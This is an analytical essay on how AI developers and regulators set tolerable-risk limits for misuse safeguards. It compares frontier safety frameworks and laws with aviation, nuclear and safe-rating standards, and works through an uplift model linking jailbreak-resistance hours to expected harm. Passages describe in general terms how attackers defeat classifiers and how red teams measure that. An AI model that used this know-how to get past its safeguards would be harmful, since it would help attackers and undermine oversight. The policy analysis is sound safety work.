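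The limit no longer appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The company now applies acceptance criteria, with a safety margin, to each risk, and will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". If xAI later finds that leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk, it may shut the system down temporarily.

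The newer framework covers more, because it treats cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as main categories of risk and addresses the probability and scale of harm rather than answers on one test. But an outsider can no longer point to a result and show that xAI should have held the model back. Meeting the old limit proved little, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model had met it.

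### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has influenced xAI's newer framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

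The Code requires a developer to set and justify its criteria for accepting risk. For the main risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyber offence, the criteria must be measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of risk are optional. The developer may go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

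The decision must include a safety margin, which allows for the ways an assessment can go wrong. The model may improve after testing, the testers may have missed what it can do, or attackers may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer decides that a universal jailbreak should take at least 40 hours to find, and its red team needs 45. Without a margin, the safeguards pass. If the developer allows for outside attackers being a third faster than its testers, the figure falls to 30 hours and the safeguards fail. (The numbers are invented, and the Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.)

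Under the Code, safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The Code doesn't specify an attack success rate or number of hours. A developer would clearly depart from it by setting no criteria, leaving out the safety margin, or releasing a model after finding its risks unacceptable. If a developer's criteria may be too generous, the European Commission's AI Office has to judge whether they are "appropriate". The Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they apply to violations of the Act rather than of the voluntary Code.

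### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, but not for how likely one may acceptably be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as one where the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so a plot that could kill 500 would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's.

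Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide whether those safeguards are adequate. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law lets them decide how much risk is acceptable, but it requires them to follow their published framework, which can make commitments that began as voluntary enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

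This gives companies a reason to avoid numerical limits. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was in a document that the company wrote to comply with California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Until xAI replaced the document in June, a release that exceeded the limit could arguably have violated state law as well as the company's own promise. A company that promises only an overall judgment faces much less legal risk. The risk also depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of the California law.

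Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but not the mere discovery of a jailbreak. If someone found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and it led to no harm, the developer would generally have no duty to report it under this provision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving courts a standard to interpret. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

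### The rules compared

| Rule | Class of harm | Standard | Limit on attack success | Who judges | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Strong argument that attackers are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe (recommended for the industry); classifiers no weaker than the first ones (company plan) | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Investigation, correction, sometimes notice to the board |
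| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Severe harm, including from biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | None | Company leadership, with a board committee overseeing | A model that falls short should not be deployed |
| Google DeepMind | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | Adequate safety case (2025 versions) | None in the 2025 versions | Internal governance body | A model that falls short should not go on general release |
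| xAI, June 2026 | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | Risk acceptable with a safety margin | None; fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in the December 2025 version | xAI | No release; possible temporary shutdown |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks | Acceptable with a safety margin; robust to jailbreaks | None | Developer first, then the AI Office | Restriction or withdrawal; fines under the AI Act |
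| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a framework and follow it | None | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Publish a framework and report incidents | None | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Why there are so few numbers

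In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, some of which set numerical limits. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

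The researchers graded published documents, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's safeguards are weak. The company might have a careful internal limit that it hasn't disclosed. The scores also predate the 2026 rewrites, although xAI's number has since disappeared, which hardly suggests improvement on this point. A missing risk tolerance is a serious gap for anyone checking whether a developer has met its target, however good the safeguards are, because they have nothing to compare the results with.

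Developers have given reasons for qualitative wording, though not in answer to SaferAI. Anthropic's main reason is that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will make it safe. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer so that tests would catch a dangerous ability well before a model reached it. Anthropic removed the figure in 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It has also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid. xAI argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to anticipate them all.

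These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for expected deaths, but weaker reasons to have no figures at all. A developer can specify how long its red team should go without breaking the safeguards before a release, even if it doesn't know the annual probability of a biological attack, and it can revise the figure when it learns more. xAI's experience shows that a badly chosen number can give false comfort, but the company could have fixed much of the problem by stating which jailbreaks the test included and setting separate limits for the most dangerous questions.

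Anthropic concedes that flexible wording lets one developer's idea of a good risk assessment differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer that third parties judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. That would take the decision away from the company that profits from the release. The outside judges would still have to decide what counts as "significantly more likely" or "reliably", and two panels could reach opposite conclusions from the same red-team results unless someone had specified beforehand which results count as failure.

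## How aviation, nuclear power and security engineering justify their limits

AI companies have mostly avoided numerical limits on risk, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have used them for decades. The designer of an airliner must show that any given catastrophic failure will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In the United States, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. These limits are a little less precise than they look, because engineers and officials arrived at them through rough estimates, comparisons and some convenient assumptions. They also don't base decisions on the numbers alone.

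Designers of safes, ciphers and guarded buildings have a different problem, because someone will try to defeat their work. They usually state how much effort a particular kind of attacker would need, rather than a probability of failure. AI misuse also involves attackers, so a limit borrowed from aviation may not mean the same thing for AI safeguards.

### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, British regulators derived it from the airliner's certification in four steps:

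1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls.
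4. They divided the allowance equally among the 100, which left one in a billion for each.

The regulators took the last two steps because they had found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. They assumed there were 100 failure conditions, without counting them, and gave each a fixed share. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could therefore meet the limit for each one and still reach three times the overall allowance.

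The FAA calls a failure condition "extremely improbable" if its probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in total, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of happening at least once. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be seven or eight. The FAA says its probability figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with other precautions, have been acceptably safe in service.

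The permitted rate depends on how bad the failure would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

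A design can meet the number in the last row and still fail certification. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA also won't accept a calculation as proof that a failure can't happen if experience suggests it can. Engineers can't test every possible state of a complex system, so the agency accepts evidence of a disciplined development process and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

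The FAA also has a rule for faults that go unnoticed. In one of its examples, a hidden fault and an active fault would together cause a catastrophe. The hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present and the active fault has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of occurring, so the chance of both is one in a billion. The design still breaks the rule, because the FAA caps the probability of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000. Without the cap, an airline could fly for months with a broken backup and rely on the main system never failing.

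### A tenth of a percent of everyday risk

In 1954, Congress told nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to define it. For the next two decades, they judged reactors by making pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that regulators did not directly address "how safe is safe enough?" After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its objectives better.

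The NRC settled on two comparisons, which it adopted for a trial period in 1983:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 50 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

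If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first objective is 5 in 10 million. The reasoning is that people already live with the larger risk and would hardly notice the addition. According to the NRC, the policy was not a regulation but influenced how the agency decides whether existing plants need safety improvements.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also compared nuclear power with coal, a competing source of electricity. In 1980, it estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt hours would kill between 10 and 200 people. For a nuclear plant producing as much electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than two.

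To check a reactor against the health objectives, analysts have to estimate the chance that its core melts, that radioactive material escapes, and that the material reaches people who haven't evacuated. The NRC considered such estimates very uncertain, especially for the later steps, so in 1982 it proposed a simpler guideline that the probability of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. Regulators came to use two yearly frequencies per reactor as proxies for the health objectives: 1 in 10,000 for core damage, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release early enough to reach people before they evacuate.

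How reliably a stand-in limits harm depends on the assumption that connects the two. Suppose a large early release would kill a given neighbour 5% of the time. A release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year then gives that neighbour a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million, which just meets the health objective for prompt deaths. If the true figure were 20%, a reactor could meet the release limit and still pose four times the risk the objective allows.

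The advisory committee didn't want to rely only on preventing meltdowns. It thought engineers would struggle to show with high confidence that the frequency of meltdowns was much below 1 in 10,000, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and complicated combinations of failures. It proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so a plant would need good evidence for its containment as well as for its reactor.

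Other proposals from the period differed widely. Chauncey Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on a person's yearly risk of death, comparable to the routine risks people accept, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Two analysts at General Atomics, a reactor company, drew up alternative limits for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor. One allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1. The choice between them depended on whether society wanted a "balanced" policy or an especially cautious one, which no engineering calculation could determine.

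### Britain's three bands

British regulators use two risk limits. For nuclear plants, Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator may run the plant only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle that comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

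ALARP tilts the comparison of cost and benefit towards safety. Suppose a new valve would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator considers a factor of five gross, the operator has to buy the valve. At a price of £20 million it could refuse. (These numbers are invented, and the law sets no fixed factor.)

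The duty also continues after the plant is running. If a measure that was too expensive when the plant opened becomes cheap ten years later, the operator has to adopt it. The American policy of 1983 was less demanding in this respect. It valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (one unit of radiation dose to one person), and it applied this test mainly to plants that missed an objective. A plant that met every objective needed no further cost-benefit analysis. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had wanted $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure came to $10 million per life.

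Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues consider ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation. The vagueness would be more of a problem for AI companies, which currently judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. A British operator can't decide on its own that another safeguard would be impracticable, because an inspector or a court may disagree. It also can't use cost to justify a risk in the unacceptable band. If a developer adopted the ALARP wording without an upper limit on risk or an outside judge, it would promise little more than to keep balancing safety against expense.

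The thresholds between the bands also vary widely across regulators. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, while 1 in a billion is unacceptable under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, though it covers different activities.

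### Would the same reasons support a limit for AI misuse?

Concorde's regulators could start from the past accident rate of airliners, which had flown enough hours to produce one. Nobody has a comparable rate for mass-casualty attacks carried out with an AI model's help. A few years without such an attack would not be strong evidence of low risk, since developers keep replacing the models with more capable ones. Fraud risk is easier to measure, because banks and police forces already count losses and can see whether they rise.

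Comparing an added risk with an existing one works best when the existing risk is large and well measured, as the risk of accidental death is. Biological terrorism kills nobody in most years, so 0.1% of its usual toll is zero, and 0.1% of its long-run average depends on a guess about a disaster that hasn't happened. Koessler and colleagues also warn against stating an added risk only as a percentage. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

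Many regulators have copied a limit from another industry, which may be why so many fields use a limit of a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death per person. Copying this limit for AI would be a mistake, because a widely available model could contribute to harm almost anywhere. A plant that exposes 100,000 neighbours to this risk causes an expected one death every ten years. If an AI model exposed everyone in the world to the same risk, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year.

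Some limits come from weighing harms against benefits. Maritime regulators used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to calculate how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death. They estimated the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

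Consent is a weaker justification for the risk of AI misuse than for the risk of flying. Airline passengers choose to fly and get the trip in return. People who live near a reactor may not have chosen it, but they may use its electricity, and the NRC sought public comments on its goals. A patient whose hospital shuts down after a ransomware attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. This is a reason to set stricter limits than people accept for risks they choose. American oil and gas facilities already face tighter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Consent also matters when deciding who should set the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk, though they encourage companies to start experimenting now.

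The argument for treating very large accidents more strictly applies most directly to weapons. The reactor committee wanted one accident that killed many people to count for more than many small accidents with the same total deaths, so it proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If this coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, as is common, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that each kill one person still count as 1,000. Someone who accepts this reasoning should demand a lower expected death toll from biological misuse than from many small attacks, even before considering how hard a pandemic would be to stop.

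### How security engineers rate resistance

Anyone with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so manufacturers compete on how long it takes. UL Solutions, the American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, has its staff attack sample safes. A TL-15 safe withstands skilled testers using hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe withstands a longer list of tools for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe also withstands cutting torches. The test counts only the time spent working on the safe, so a real burglary would usually take longer.

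The rating is useful because the owner can compare it with how long help will take to arrive. If guards arrive ten minutes after the alarm sounds, 15 minutes of resistance is enough, but even an hour is too short if burglars can disable the alarm at the start of a long weekend.

Cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it with the best known method, which for a good cipher is trying the possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. An attacker with time to try a millionth of the keys has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one, so effort can be converted into a probability of success. Few other defences can support a near-zero claim so convincingly, though this one still depends on nobody finding a faster method.

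A cipher's rating can also become outdated as computing power gets cheaper. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which uses 56-bit keys, in 1977. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because, it said, there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases." It still intended plants to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. The NRC uses a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. The public version describes well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have an accomplice inside. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. Teams of mock attackers periodically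 test whether a plant's guards can stop them.

The threat that American nuclear plants must defend against also has an upper limit. They don't have to be able to defeat an enemy state's armed forces, because that is the government's responsibility. An operator can therefore meet the standard even though a sufficiently powerful attacker would succeed.

### Why an attacker doesn't have a failure rate

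Engineers can run a thousand pumps for a year, count the breakdowns, and expect a similar number the next year if conditions stay the same. The FAA applies its probabilities only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable", and it doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by flight crews or mechanics, even though they are trying to keep the aircraft safe. People who are looking for ways to defeat a safeguard are even harder to predict.

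A classifier's failure rate on random wordings can understate the risk from attackers, who choose their wordings deliberately. Suppose a harmful request could be worded in 10 million ways, and the classifier misses ten of them. If people picked wordings at random, one request in a million would get through. But an attacker who finds one of the ten can use it every time.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, since a refusal may show them what to change, whereas an aircraft part that holds on one flight doesn't make another part more likely to fail on the next. Attackers share jailbreaks too, so one discovery can affect a whole service within a day. The nearest equivalent in aviation would be a saboteur who could trigger the same design fault in every aircraft at once.

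Redundancy protects less against attackers for the same reason. The FAA doesn't let designers assume that a system and its backup fail independently, so designers have to look for events, such as fires or maintenance errors, that could disable both. An attacker will look for the same kind of shared weakness, such as a disguised request that gets past both the model and its classifiers.

Attackers respond to defences. A burglar who finds better locks may try the house next door, and a scammer may likewise switch from a stricter model to a competitor's. A developer could then report a large fall in successful attacks on its own service while the total number of victims hardly changed.

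Probabilities can be useful against crime. Insurers can use them to price burglary cover because there are many burglars, most have ordinary skills, and last year's claims are a fair guide to this year's. Scams made with AI models are similar. A developer can estimate how many succeed, set a target for reducing them and check whether it has met the target, as long as it repeats the measurement after each change in the safeguards. There is no comparable population of people trying to cause a pandemic, so a developer will usually have more evidence for how much effort its safeguards can withstand than for a yearly probability of attack.

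### The case for borrowing probability limits

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want AI companies and regulators to define limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, mainly because such limits refer directly to what society cares about. A model's test scores or the amount of computing used to train it can single out the wrong systems as dangerous, because neither is itself a harm. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars can also apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a common unit, a company might spend heavily on reducing one danger while tolerating a far greater chance of death from another.

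They also argue that setting a limit in advance makes rationalisation harder. A company that has spent a year preparing a release has strong reasons to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If it had already named the level at which it would stop, it would have to explain why it changed its mind. And because a risk limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can replace today's classifiers with better safeguards without changing the limit.

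The paper acknowledges substantial problems with estimating AI risk. Estimates rely mostly on models and expert judgment because there have been few incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack. A firm limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. The paper suggests using outside assessors, or having different people estimate separate stages of an attack so that no single person controls the final figure.

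For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues do not want a risk estimate to decide a release by itself. If the estimate exceeds the limit, a company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. In 1982, the NRC similarly intended its numerical guidelines to aid professional judgment, not replace it. Koessler and colleagues' proposal is better and more cautious than copying aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

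The paper is less useful for misuse because it draws on aviation, nuclear power, shipping and the transport of dangerous goods, where the limits it discusses mostly concern accidents. Its caveat about scarce data covers part of the problem, but more data on attackers would not make their behaviour as stable as a pump's failure rate. If the number of serious attackers doubled after a war or a famous attack, even a careful estimate based on the previous decade would be wrong. Estimates of misuse risk therefore need to specify the attackers they assume, as a design basis threat does, and be revised when those attackers change.

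The third step of the aviation derivation is also hard to apply to AI in practice. Aircraft designers can list what happens if each of an aircraft's functions fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating AI misuse as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Until a developer does, it can't divide a total allowance of risk among the scenarios and be confident that it has included them all.

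### Which parts carry over

Aviation's severity table carries over well. It gives the developer a reason to set a stricter limit for help with a biological weapon than for help with a scam, and to write both down before testing. A developer that divides its limits this way should also check the total, because each of ten categories could look safe while the combined risk was more than the developer meant to accept. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the sum.

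The rule that no single failure should cause a catastrophe also applies to AI safeguards. It would mean that no single classifier outage, stolen account or jailbreak should be enough to give someone sustained help with a weapon. The rule is hard to meet for a model that people can download, because training may be the only safeguard left.

The cap on hidden faults is perhaps the most useful rule to borrow, since it doesn't require anyone to predict attackers. If a classifier is silently off for 1 hour in every 1,000, it is off for about nine hours a year. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover its contractor traffic for about a year. A developer could set a maximum time that a safeguard may be down unnoticed, then check all its traffic often enough to stay within that limit.

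Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure itself should not be applied to AI safeguards. It is a rate per flight hour, and chatbot use has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. Developers also could not show such a low rate by testing alone.

A developer could adopt nuclear power's practice of setting limits on stand-ins for harm, provided that it states how each one relates to harm. A capability threshold, like a core-damage frequency, is easier to assess than deaths. If a developer claims that keeping novices from getting a series of answers keeps expected deaths below some limit, others should be able to see and challenge the assumptions that link the two. The committee set separate limits for meltdown and release. A developer could likewise set one limit for how hard the safeguards are to get past and another for how quickly the provider detects and bans a person who has done so, so that good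 results on the first would not excuse neglect of the second.

Unlike a reduction target or a near-zero target, ALARP requires developers to keep improving their safeguards after the target has been met. If a new classifier would stop a few more attacks with almost no added burden on honest users, the developer should install it even if the old one met the target. ALARP is less suited to deciding whether to release the model, because a risk that is too high should not be accepted however burdensome it would be to reduce.

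Safe ratings are the most natural format for a near-zero target. The developer names the attacker's skill, budget and tools, and the hours of work the safeguards should withstand. It should also state whether those hours include time spent waiting for a new account after a ban, just as safe ratings define which minutes count. A burglar who breaks into a safe rated for 15 minutes has to do the work again on the next safe, but a jailbreak can be copied. The developer's rating therefore has to cover copies too, unless the developer can find and block them before many people use them.

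Of the three security models, cryptography transfers least well to AI safeguards. Nobody has a mathematical argument that finding a jailbreak must take a certain amount of work, so 40 hours of failed attacks measures only what those testers could do with their methods. Better attack tools could cut the time sharply, as cheaper computers did for old ciphers. A target in hours should have an expiry date, after which the developer tests again with the tools attackers have by then.

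A design basis threat requires the developer to state which attackers it isn't defending against. Few companies could promise to keep a determined foreign intelligence service from misusing a public model, and a safety target that implicitly includes such attackers will probably be missed. The danger remains when they are excluded, so if a state could do unacceptable harm with the model, the developer has to limit access or the government has to take responsibility for that part of the risk, as it does for a military attack on a reactor.

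## Working out a safeguard target from a tolerable amount of harm

A developer that has decided how much harm it can tolerate can work backwards to how often its safeguards can be allowed to fail. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to estimate the inputs, several of which nobody has measured, and to choose what to compare the model with.

### A small example

As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt a large-scale attack. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives an average of one success every 20 years. With an unprotected model, that chance rises to 2%, which gives an average of one success a year. The model adds 0.95 successes a year.

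Now the developer adds safeguards. To keep things simple, assume that they either hold, so that the attacker gets no help at all, or fail, so that the attacker gets everything the unprotected model could give. The largest share of attackers for whom they may fail is then

f = L / (a × (p_pre − p_none))

where L is the tolerable number of added successes a year, a is the number of attempts, p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected model, and p_none is the chance without AI.

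If the developer tolerates 0.1 added successes a year, or one every ten years, the safeguards can fail for about 10% of attackers, which is a reduction target of roughly tenfold. If it tolerates only 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years, with the other assumptions unchanged, they can fail for only about 0.1%. This is a near-zero target, because 999 out of 1,000 serious attackers have to fail however persistent they are.

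The severity of the harm can make the same difference. A developer that tolerates 100 expected deaths a year can accept an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year if each one kills 1,000 people, but only 0.001 if each kills 100,000.

These are shares of attackers who succeed at least once during a campaign. If each attacker makes 100 independent tries, a 10% share corresponds to a success rate of about 0.1% per try, and a 0.1% share corresponds to about 0.001% per try.

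### The full calculation

Real safeguards mostly slow attackers down, so Clymer and colleagues measure protection in time. Their "uplift model" estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds, given how much extra time attackers need and how many of them would spend it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
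| T, with density f_T(t) | The time an attacker is willing to invest, and how common each length of time is | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant | Equation 4 |
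| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Total time an attacker needs to evade safeguards for r requests | Red-team tests |

(T is a time here. The same paper also uses the letter for the harm threshold.) R stands for expected yearly damage and U for the damage the assistant adds:

1. U(post) = R(post) − R(none)
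2. R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt
3. R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt
4. p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals average the chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers are willing to invest. Equation 4 accounts for the safeguards. An attacker making three requests a day needs 30 days to make 90 requests to an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up after 60 days doesn't reach that chance of success.

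In the paper's May 2025 version, Equation 2 mistakenly uses p_pre instead of p_none. The intended term is clear because R(none) is defined as the risk with no assistant deployed, and p_none would otherwise appear in none of the four equations. Anyone who copied the printed formulas into a spreadsheet would subtract the risk of the unprotected assistant from that of the safeguarded one, so the added harm could never be above zero and any safeguard would pass.

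Equation 4 also needs a floor at p_none. If evasion takes long enough, the equation gives a p_post below p_none, which would mean that attackers keep using the assistant when they could do better without it.

In the small example with three kinds of attacker, the safeguards lengthen one month's work to three months and three months' work to twelve.

| Time the attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
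|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.7% | 11% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 2% | 0.35% |

With 50 attempts a year, the model now adds 0.125 successes instead of 0.95. That is a large reduction, but 0.125 is still over a limit of 0.1. Just over half of the remaining successes come from the 10% of attackers who will work for a year. The developer's red team can't find out how large that group is. If it were 20% of attackers, and the one-month group 50%, the model would add 0.19 successes a year.

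The red team can estimate E(r). Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time they would have lost. A second team measures that lost time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This will be harder for some assumptions than for others. For example, they assume a fixed number of attempts a year, although a tool that makes success more likely could tempt more people to try. They also assume that attempts are independent, which a shared jailbreak undermines, and that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, which is doubtful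 for harms that need only a few requests. They concede that their kind of argument is difficult to make for such harms.

### Which inputs drive the answer

Changing one input at a time in the small example, with the limit kept at 0.1 added successes a year, gives these results:

| Change | Added successes a year, no safeguards | Share of attackers for whom safeguards may fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 10.5% |
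| 500 attempts instead of 50 | 9.5 | 1.1% |
| 5 attempts | 0.095 | No safeguards needed |
| 10% success with the unprotected model instead of 2% | 4.95 | 2% |
| 0.5% success with the unprotected model | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.01% success without AI instead of 0.1% | 0.995 | 10.1% |
| 1% success without AI | 0.5 | 20% |
| Ten times the damage per success, with the limit fixed in deaths | 0.95 | 1.1% |

How strict the target must be is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so an estimate of either that is ten times too low makes the target ten times too lax. The chance of success without AI hardly matters while it is small, and becomes decisive only when it is close to the chance of success with the model.

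Developers can test what their model does and how long its safeguards last, but they have little information about how many people want to commit mass murder.

Developers could also meet the limit without changing the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures elsewhere in society, such as using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, reduce either the chance that a misuse attempt succeeds or the damage it does when it succeeds.

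### How uncertain the inputs are in biology

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model's six inputs include the number of people with relevant training, the share who could and would try, and the number of deaths. In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan the attack. Without safeguards, this raises the estimated chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% a year.

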